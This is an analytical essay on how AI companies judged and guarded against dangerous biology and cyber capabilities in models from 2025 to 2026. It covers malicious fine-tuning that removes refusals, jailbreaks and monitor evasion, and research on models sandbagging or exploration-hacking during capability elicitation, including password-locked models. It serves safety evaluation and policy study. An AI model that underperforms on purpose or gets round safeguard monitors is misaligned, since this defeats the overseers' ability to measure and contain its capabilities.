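| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI had designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's *d* of 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax.

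A high p-value in such a test usually means only that the researchers failed to show a large effect. These p-values are so close to 1, however, that the reverse test, of whether the effect was smaller than 0.6, would have given p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the protected agent did not help novices a great deal with these quizzes, but it does not rule out a moderate effect. If the two groups are treated as independent, the published intervals are compatible with effects from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on the abrin quiz.

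OpenAI took the result as reassurance that novices could not easily get dangerous help from the product. But a weak result could mean that the model lacked the ability, that the safeguards worked, or that an hour was too short.

### What had changed since April

The agent was somewhat more capable than o3, mainly at research that draws on many sources. But OpenAI's preparations and the way it handled uncertainty seem to have changed more than the model did. In April the company was still increasing its investment in safeguards. By July it had a system that checked all of the agent's traffic, and it was willing to classify the agent as High without deciding whether it had reached that threshold.

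OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies the classification to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5. SecureBio found it broadly similar to o3, with scores of 41.4% and 42.0% on its virology test, where human experts averaged 22.6%. On a new OpenAI test of fixing real laboratory errors, gpt-5-thinking beat o3 by one percentage point.

OpenAI again said that it lacked definitive evidence and that the model was "on the cusp" of High. In April it had used the same description when it decided that o3 was below the threshold. In August it treated the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". If the purpose is to prepare for later models, High becomes their default classification. OpenAI needs no new finding to keep that classification and has little reason to drop it as long as it expects its models to improve.

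This was probably a better policy than waiting for proof, but it raises an awkward question about o3. That model had similar scores, and OpenAI had released it on the argument that it was not dangerous enough to need High safeguards. OpenAI had put significant protections on o3, but it had not had to write the formal report that High requires to show that the protections were sufficient.

### How Google's alert threshold works

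Google DeepMind's alert threshold allows for uncertainty in advance. In the earlier notation, *m* is the testers' best result, *T* is the critical level, and *g* is the largest possible shortfall in testing. Suppose the company sets the threshold at *A* = *T* − *g*. A model with *m* < *A* is then below *T*, even with the largest shortfall. A model with *m* ≥ *A* may already have reached *T*. Because the company responds at *A*, it can start treating a model as dangerous before it knows whether the model is.

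This is an idealised version. Google DeepMind does not publish a value for *g*, and it relies heavily on expert judgement in biology, so there is no single score to compare with *A*.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel, reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), this conclusion rested mainly on the model's general capabilities and an exercise with eight internal and seven external experts. The experts worked through the stages of an attack as someone with few resources would have to carry it out, then estimated how much the model would improve the attacker's chances and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the attacker's chances without the model varied, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

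Other evidence was less worrying. Although the model scored higher than its predecessors on every multiple-choice benchmark reported, its written answers did not consistently get a user past all the bottlenecks. Outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice. Google DeepMind concluded that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, and launched it with safeguards in the meantime.

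These safeguards included measures to block dangerous answers, limits on each person's use of the model, automated monitoring followed by human review, and action against abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed the safety case before launch. The company's security already met the standard its framework recommended for this level, so assuming the model had crossed the threshold did not require stronger protection for the weights.

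Google DeepMind does not always assume that a model has crossed the critical level when it reaches an alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro had earlier reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Deep Think did too, but the company judged both to be below the critical level. It still added safeguards and tested more often.

### Whether Google lifted the provisional status

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) reported that later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level for CBRN weapons, and that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, had not even reached the alert threshold. The company still kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro, again as a precaution.

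So a company can lift a provisional classification, but this case is less informative than it could have been. Google DeepMind gave its conclusion about Deep Think in half a sentence and did not describe the analysis behind it. It had also revised its framework in September. The old critical level was based on whether a model gave a poorly resourced attacker significant help that substantially increased the ability to cause mass casualties, while the new one was based on added expected harm.

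The company described the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, but the change makes the two results hard to compare. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about the same on virology troubleshooting, yet only Deep Think had set off an alert. The change in framework probably explains part of this difference. Google DeepMind also had other evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous than its scores might suggest. Experts found that it mostly saved time and didn't provide the detail an attacker would need, and outside testers found that it was sometimes worse than no help for people with less technical training.

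By then the company was also describing its practice as a general rule. If it could not rule out that a model had reached a critical level, it would designate the model as having reached it and apply the corresponding safeguards.

In cybersecurity, Google DeepMind used further testing to determine whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the critical level. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the previous generation, and so passed the alert threshold. The company had expected these challenges to become too easy and had worked with an outside firm on a harder set of 13 that simulated complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, and the company concluded that the model was below the critical level. Testers cannot simulate the making of a biological weapon as safely as they can simulate a whole network attack.

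### xAI and Grok 4

xAI reached a similar position with less explanation. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the company had released Grok 4 without a safety report. When xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared in August, it listed scores of 60% to 71% on the text questions of a virology test where experts averaged 22%, and 44% to 47% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols where experts averaged 38%.

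Biology was xAI's greatest concern, and the company had added filters to all its products that were meant to block detailed help with the critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons. xAI did not formally assume that Grok 4 had crossed a threshold. It argued that high scores showed a greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk", and that the model posed a low risk overall with its safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) shows that the company kept filters against both kinds of weapon on that model.

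SecureBio's results for GPT-5 allow a rough comparison because several models answered the same text-only virology questions. The scores were 46.0% for gpt-5-thinking, which had a High classification; 45.8% for Grok 4, which had filters but no formal classification; and 44.8% for o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High.

### Whether the safeguards could bear the weight

In August 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety practices on the blog AI Lab Watch, wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that until three months earlier, companies had said their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Now four of them said their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities but that safeguards made them safe. These companies therefore had to prevent both misuse of the models they hosted and theft of the weights. Stein-Perlman thought none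 of the four had fully shown that it could do this.

| Company | Stein-Perlman on misuse of the hosted model | Stein-Perlman on theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reasonable plan and decent evidence, but not a complete safety case | Adequate if its claims are true, but its exclusion of many insiders is dubious |
| OpenAI | Much the same, with somewhat less published | Nothing substantive published, and probably slightly above SL2 |
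| Google DeepMind | Almost no information about the safeguards | Its claim to meet SL2 is credible, but SL2 is not enough |
| xAI | Unclear what the filters are or how well they work | Its claim to stop motivated non-state attackers is very implausible |

SL2 is a level on a security scale developed by the research organisation RAND. Stein-Perlman thought current models needed SL3, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. He also reported that Grok 4 answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin, but acknowledged that xAI might have intended its filters to be narrow.

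Stein-Perlman thought most of the risk would come from more powerful future models, especially if states stole them or they acted against their developers' intentions. He considered misuse of hosted models a smaller danger, but he worried that companies were already struggling with the easier problems. His judgements depend heavily on what each company published, so his verdict on Google DeepMind partly reflects its secrecy. But a company that relies on safeguards is asking outsiders to trust them, which is hard to do without evidence.

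The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit working to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, was more positive about OpenAI. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran praised the company for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence, and called this kind of precaution essential. Teran also welcomed the detailed system card and extensive outside testing, and wanted other developers to follow OpenAI's example.

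Teran was praising the decision, though, and left open whether the safeguards would work. They might fail against jailbreaks, or OpenAI might detect malicious users too slowly. OpenAI also still had to show that it could vet the researchers it planned to give less restricted access. Stein-Perlman, who was asking mainly about performance, had similar doubts.

OpenAI's own tests give some support to both writers. On deliberately difficult examples, its main monitor caught 84% of the dangerous biological content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched all of them. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, attacked the agent for 40 hours and got past some of the defences but not all of them. It thought the agent was more resistant than comparable models,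 but warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system.

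## gpt-oss and worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI took the opposite course with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released on 5 August 2025, the same week it classified GPT-5 as High. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to make it as dangerous as they could, and then tested it. OpenAI concluded that even this version was below the High threshold.

OpenAI could not have handled gpt-oss as it handled GPT-5, because safeguards such as filters and account bans work only while the developer hosts the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company cannot add protections or revoke access once the weights are public. A developer can still assume that a model it plans to release openly is dangerous, but it would then have to keep the weights private.

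The model's trained refusals are included in the released weights, but attackers can remove them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues ran biochemical and cyber tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes, with and without their safeguards. Larger models showed more dangerous ability when the safeguards were removed. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal from West Point, reported that open models modified in this way had almost no guardrails left. Some researchers are trying to build refusals that survive retraining, but Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, warn that such defences are very hard to evaluate and can easily look more durable than they are.

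### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, pointed out that refusal rates reveal little about a model once a determined attacker has retrained it. They did the retraining themselves and called it malicious fine-tuning.

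They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding desired answers), and the ability to collect specialised data. The attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. This budget was generous, since OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour.

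The High threshold for biology concerns novices, who could not retrain the model this way themselves. But one skilled group could do it and post the result online for anyone to use. To estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could achieve, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which few outsiders could match.

OpenAI's researchers studied biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was too far from the High capability threshold for modest retraining to matter.

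### What the retraining achieved

The first step was to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning it kept its scores on general benchmarks.

The researchers then trained two specialised versions. They trained the biology version to search the web while it reasoned, using existing question sets and material prepared with experts. They also gave it extra training in its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 hacking puzzles, with a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions so that it couldn't look up the answers. OpenAI released neither version.

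For comparison, they tested three leading open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse. The scores below are percentages on the four internal biology tests.

| Test | gpt-oss as built | Refusals removed | Browsing and biology training added | Best other open model | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
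| Long answers about making biological weapons | 0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 72.0 | About 20 |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 80 (consensus) |
| Correcting faulty published protocols | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 42 (median) |
| Correcting faulty unpublished protocols | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 32.2 | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

The retrained model scored about the same as o3 on the first two tests and clearly worse on both protocol tests. On laboratory know-how, it is a point ahead of o3 in the paper's text but slightly behind in the scores and the model card. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average.

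Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding browsing. On the test of laboratory know-how, for example, browsing raised the score from 67.0% to 75.4%, and specialised biology training added only another 0.3 points. Across all four tests, that training added 0.3 to 4.6 points. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model did not help.

These gains may have been small because the model was already close to its limit, in which case OpenAI had found something near the worst case. Or the training may have been poor, and a better set of exercises would have achieved more. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Several different methods all achieved little, which is some evidence that the model was near its limit, though the same team chose all of them.

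In cybersecurity, the retraining barely helped. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. On professional-level puzzles, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Many failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking. The researchers also tried training the model on another model's successful solutions and having it choose among several next steps, but no method added more than four points.

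A patient attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues modelled the share of puzzles solved within *k* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α), where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and α accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail for the same reasons. From this curve they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching published code for flaws, but it is much less practical for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

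### Whether "below High" follows

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. In biology, the argument depends heavily on a comparison with o3. The retrained model was on average no better than o3, which the group had decided in April was below High.

In the notation used earlier, OpenAI needs *m* + *g* < *T*: the retrained model's score plus the largest plausible shortfall in testing must stay below the threshold. If *m*₃ is o3's score, this is the same as

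*g* < (*T* − *m*₃) + (*m*₃ − *m*).

The conclusion that gpt-oss is below High therefore holds only if any ability OpenAI failed to draw out of it is smaller than o3's distance from the threshold plus gpt-oss's distance behind o3. OpenAI had described its models in April as "on the cusp" of High, so o3's distance from the threshold may have been small. The retrained model was 11 points behind o3 on published protocols and 6.5 points behind on unpublished ones, but only about a point or less behind on the other two tests. The conclusion thus depends mainly on the model's weakness at troubleshooting laboratory work. According to the model card, gpt-oss also cannot process images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

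OpenAI had not retrained o3 in the same way, and its verdict on that model was a judgement by the advisory group. If that judgement was wrong, the error carries over to gpt-oss. OpenAI resolved the uncertainty about GPT-5, which also scored close to o3, by adding safeguards, but it had to decide about gpt-oss on the evidence and could not undo a mistake.

A retrained gpt-oss that matched o3's ability would be more dangerous than o3, because OpenAI could not monitor it or block its users.

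Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, and their agents had only basic tools. They also did not try adding back the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out before training. An attacker might gain something by doing so, although probably not easily. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data used for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

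The estimate may also become outdated, since attackers can keep the weights and apply any better method that someone invents later.

I would not dismiss the result, though the evidence is much better as a comparison than as a ceiling.

### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to gpt-oss. The researchers had not retrained the other models or given them the same tools, so the results probably overstated gpt-oss's lead.

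The main exception is the unpublished-protocol test, on which both the original and the retrained gpt-oss beat every other open model by a statistically significant margin. Wallace and colleagues therefore acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, but they did not think it significantly advanced what open models could do.

This argument can let small increases in risk add up, as can clearing each hosted model because it is only slightly better than the last. Here, though, the increases may come from different developers. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem and said developers should also consider absolute risk. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that combining an absolute limit with a relative one seemed like the right rule, provided a different answer would really have stopped OpenAI from releasing the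 models.

### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11 of them.

METR made 17 of them. METR (2025) says it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI limited the review to improvements OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. At first it saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data and preliminary results for o4-mini, not gpt-oss.

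METR was especially concerned about the published-protocol test. OpenAI had measured o3 as better than experts on the other three of its four biology tests, so this one looked likely to decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated performance, then corrected it and retested all the models. It also added training exercises more similar to the test, and introduced the unpublished-protocol test, whose answers models could not find online.

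One recommendation was to drop the published-protocol test from OpenAI's criteria because it covered real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, replying that the test still measured something the others did not and that removing it would leave a major gap. The company also declined to rerun every test with several attempts and keep the best result, because it expected little improvement. That expectation may well have been right, but it was odd to save effort on elicitation when the aim was to find the model's maximum capability.

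METR's most important request was for clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it considered test results, threat models and safeguards holistically. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR considered this request only partly met and the other five high-urgency requests implemented. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell how far below High the retrained model was, or how much additional elicitation would have changed the decision.

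The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up, possibly with no harmful intent, that does major retraining and publishes the new weights, which others then develop further.

### How close elicitation comes to the maximum

Nobody knows the maximum capability of gpt-oss, so nobody can say what share of it OpenAI reached. But researchers have built test models whose maximum they do know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

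The share of lost performance recovered is (*m* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*), where *w* is the locked model's score, *c* is its score with the password and *m* is its score after elicitation. A share of 1 means the testers recovered all of the lost performance.

With good examples to learn from, the share of ability recovered was close to 1 for writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions. A large gap remained for explaining mistakes in code, probably because the model could not imitate the examples well. A single worked example was often enough to recover most of the ability on tasks with long answers, but the multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one type of problem could also unlock ability on others.

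The results depended heavily on the quality of the examples. When the researchers trained the locked model on answers from a weaker model, it surpassed the weaker model but did not reach its own maximum, however many examples it received. Reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI mainly used for gpt-oss, recovered most of the hidden ability when the model started from good enough examples. It can fail if the model never produces a good answer to reward.

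These results are encouraging for testers who can show the model examples of good answers, but less so for abilities beyond those of the available experts, because nobody can write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also studied only abilities the models already had. An attacker with a large budget could teach a model new abilities or give it better tools, and testers can learn little about either from a high recovery rate on a locked model.

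Later work made the hidden abilities harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues altered the locked model's internal workings as well as its answers, and found that only fine-tuning recovered its ability to write code. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still used both types of model, and found that supplying the beginning of the model's answer recovered part of the hidden ability without any training.

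Success on such models may only mean that the lock was weak. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this objection to the earlier experiments and describes models trained to resist both prompting and further training. But strengthening the lock may destroy the ability instead of hiding it, leaving testers nothing to recover.

A model may also underperform on purpose if it recognises that it is undergoing elicitation. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies this risk in a simulation of OpenAI's biology set-up.

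The research suggests that OpenAI recovered much of what gpt-oss could already do. It does not show what percentage to add to the scores, or how much a different trainer could have taught the model.

### Open-weight releases since gpt-oss

OpenAI soon reused its worst-case estimate for gpt-oss when it released the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which it had made by fine-tuning gpt-oss to classify content. It reasoned that the estimate still applied because it had used no additional biology or cybersecurity data. This seems reasonable for a small change to the same model, but it does not help with a new, more capable one.

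Such models arrived in 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government AI institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the testers had given the model initial access. Moonshot later released the weights.

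One success in ten attempts is significant because people who hold the weights can try as often as they like. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one success about 88% of the time. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate well, and a real company might notice the first failures. Still, a year earlier, no version of gpt-oss had completed any of OpenAI's simulated attacks unaided.

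Kimi K3 was well behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder suggested this might be because Moonshot trained the model on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable, as an American official had alleged. Claude Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so if the allegation is true, Kimi K3's training data would have contained little hacking material.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with some biology material for gpt-oss. This is useful for open weights because there is no filter for an attacker to switch off, and the developer does not first have to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. But an attacker may be able to collect similar material and train the model on it. The released model's scores do not show how much ability that would restore. Someone would have to retrain the model to find out,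 as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

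## The Active Site laboratory trial

OpenAI tested its retrained gpt-oss on questions and puzzles, but a person making a virus also has to keep cells alive and handle tiny volumes of liquid. By early 2025, o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew how much a model with that ability would help a beginner do the laboratory work.

Active Site, a research non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, tested this in the summer of 2025. It put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks and gave half of them access to the leading AI models of the time. These included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, both of which had precautionary classifications. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest randomised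 trial of its kind.

### Five tasks in eight weeks

Most participants were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to an internet group and 77 to an AI group. The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and journals, and could read online forums but not post on them. The AI group had all of this plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

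Together, the five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was completing the middle three, which the researchers called the core sequence. For safety, the researchers used a harmless virus and chose tasks with unrelated biological materials.

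Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocols. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

The researchers who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Two coordinators who had no part in the assessment collected the two groups' samples and shuffled them together. Active Site registered the trial in advance and fixed its analysis plan before anyone saw the results by group. It lowered the pass mark for virus production after the laboratory work ended, but still did not know who had been in which group. The Frontier Model Forum was one of three funders. Funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

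### The results

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues' one-sided test of whether the models helped gave a P-value of 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The last column divides its success rate by the internet group's.

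| Task | Internet group | AI group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Core sequence (middle three) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

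None of these differences was statistically significant, though cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group had a significantly higher success rate in cell culture, at 80% against 62.5%. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. These results suggest a real benefit, but the researchers tested several outcomes and did not adjust for the number of tests.

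The models may also have helped people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

That exception seems to have greatly affected the main result. Fourteen people in the AI group produced a virus using DNA that Active Site supplied, compared with nine in the internet group. But only four of the 14 also completed the other two core tasks, compared with five of the nine.

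Because so few people had finished, the researchers decided after the trial to fit a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that it helped at all at about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This analysis deserves less weight than the main test because it was chosen after the trial, but it is probably the best single summary of the results. On this analysis, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

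### What nine completions can exclude

The trial's result is more conclusive in percentage points than in ratios. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. This clearly excludes the 21.6-point gain Active Site had planned for, from a success rate of 18.8% without AI to 40.4% with it.

But uplift is usually expressed as a ratio, and the trial is much less informative about ratios. The planned rates give a ratio of about 2.1, well inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the core sequence. The main result is compatible with the models more than doubling a novice's chance of finishing, or cutting it by three-quarters. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes the same point about one or two lucky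 participants.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a change in the success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The two constants stand for a one-sided 5% test and a 90% chance of detecting the change. With the success rates Active Site expected, *n* is about 72, close to the 75 it planned. It would have needed about 350 people in each group, or 700 in all, to detect a doubling of the actual 6.6% success rate to 13.2%. Measuring uplift takes a larger trial when success is rarer, and success at making something dangerous should be rare.

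More than half of the beginners in the internet group learned to keep human cells alive without AI or a teacher, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Assembling DNA and producing a virus were much harder than the pilot work had suggested.

### What forecasters expected

While the trial was running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence.

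Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The samples were small, and the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance. The virologists' median prediction for the internet group was more than four times too high, so they seem to have underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner, with or without AI.

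Parry and colleagues also asked about the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They defined a major outbreak as one that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

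The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk in that case was 0.7%. So they associated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory with roughly double the risk, presumably because a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the things that prevent outbreaks. These estimates are only opinions, but developers rarely have even this much evidence connecting a test result with harm in the world.

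### Why computer-based tasks gave a different answer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on biology tasks done at a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

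An obvious explanation is that a model can do most of a computer task itself, whereas a novice in a laboratory still has to do the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes from the two studies that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Some of what the participants told Active Site fits this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. Between the second week and the last, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping.

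But a later analysis suggests that a lack of physical skill was only part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague (2026) worked with researchers at RAND to review the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on choosing the right pieces from a supplied collection, a step in the DNA task that needs no laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as requesting the correct pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those in the laboratory.

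In their final attempts, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, whereas 12 out of 56 would be 21%. The models had frequently given incorrect advice, which beginners would have had trouble recognizing.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the DNA task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose the wrong pieces might also have been worse at the lab work. Still, it shows how much the trial's result could depend on a kind of error that developers can fix.

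### The 2025 precautions in hindsight

The trial could support the view that the 2025 precautions were excessive. The models gave novices less help than most experts had predicted, even though Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and let people attempt the tasks separately rather than as one project. The trial also used a virus that is easier to make than influenza.

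The top of the trial's interval for a typical task, 2.62, is just below the 2.8 threshold for acceptable uplift that Anthropic used when it tested Claude Opus 4, but the two ratios measure different things. Anthropic's compared average scores for written plans, and Active Site's compared the shares of people who succeeded. The participants also used models from three companies, so the trial gives no separate estimate for Opus 4.

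The trial makes it less likely that the models of mid-2025 gave the average novice a large advantage, but it does not show that the precautions were a mistake. Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4 in May 2025, and Hong and colleagues did not publish their results until February 2026. In the meantime, the people best placed to predict the results expected the models to more than double novices' success. A precaution against a plausible danger can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be smaller than it looked. The main result is also compatible with a doubling of novices' success, which leaves these models in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity".

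The trial may also have greatly understated what a capable misuser could get from the models, because it measured the models and their users together. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although they could have photographed their cells and asked what was wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

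This argument has limits when the threshold is about novices. A novice attacker would also ask poor questions and overlook wrong answers, so some of the shortfall should count in the measurement. People who used the models more also didn't do clearly better at cell culture, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. The stronger argument is that participants had only 156 hours, while an attacker with the year that Anthropic allows for could learn both the laboratory work and how to use the model.

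The argument that the trial understates how much AI helps novices is strongest for later models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and handle badly written questions much better. The *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* review says that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments, evading the screening of DNA orders and automating laboratory work. These findings don't show that a novice with a 2026 model would succeed in the laboratory, but a developer could not responsibly use the 2025 result to rule out dangerous capability in a 2026 model.

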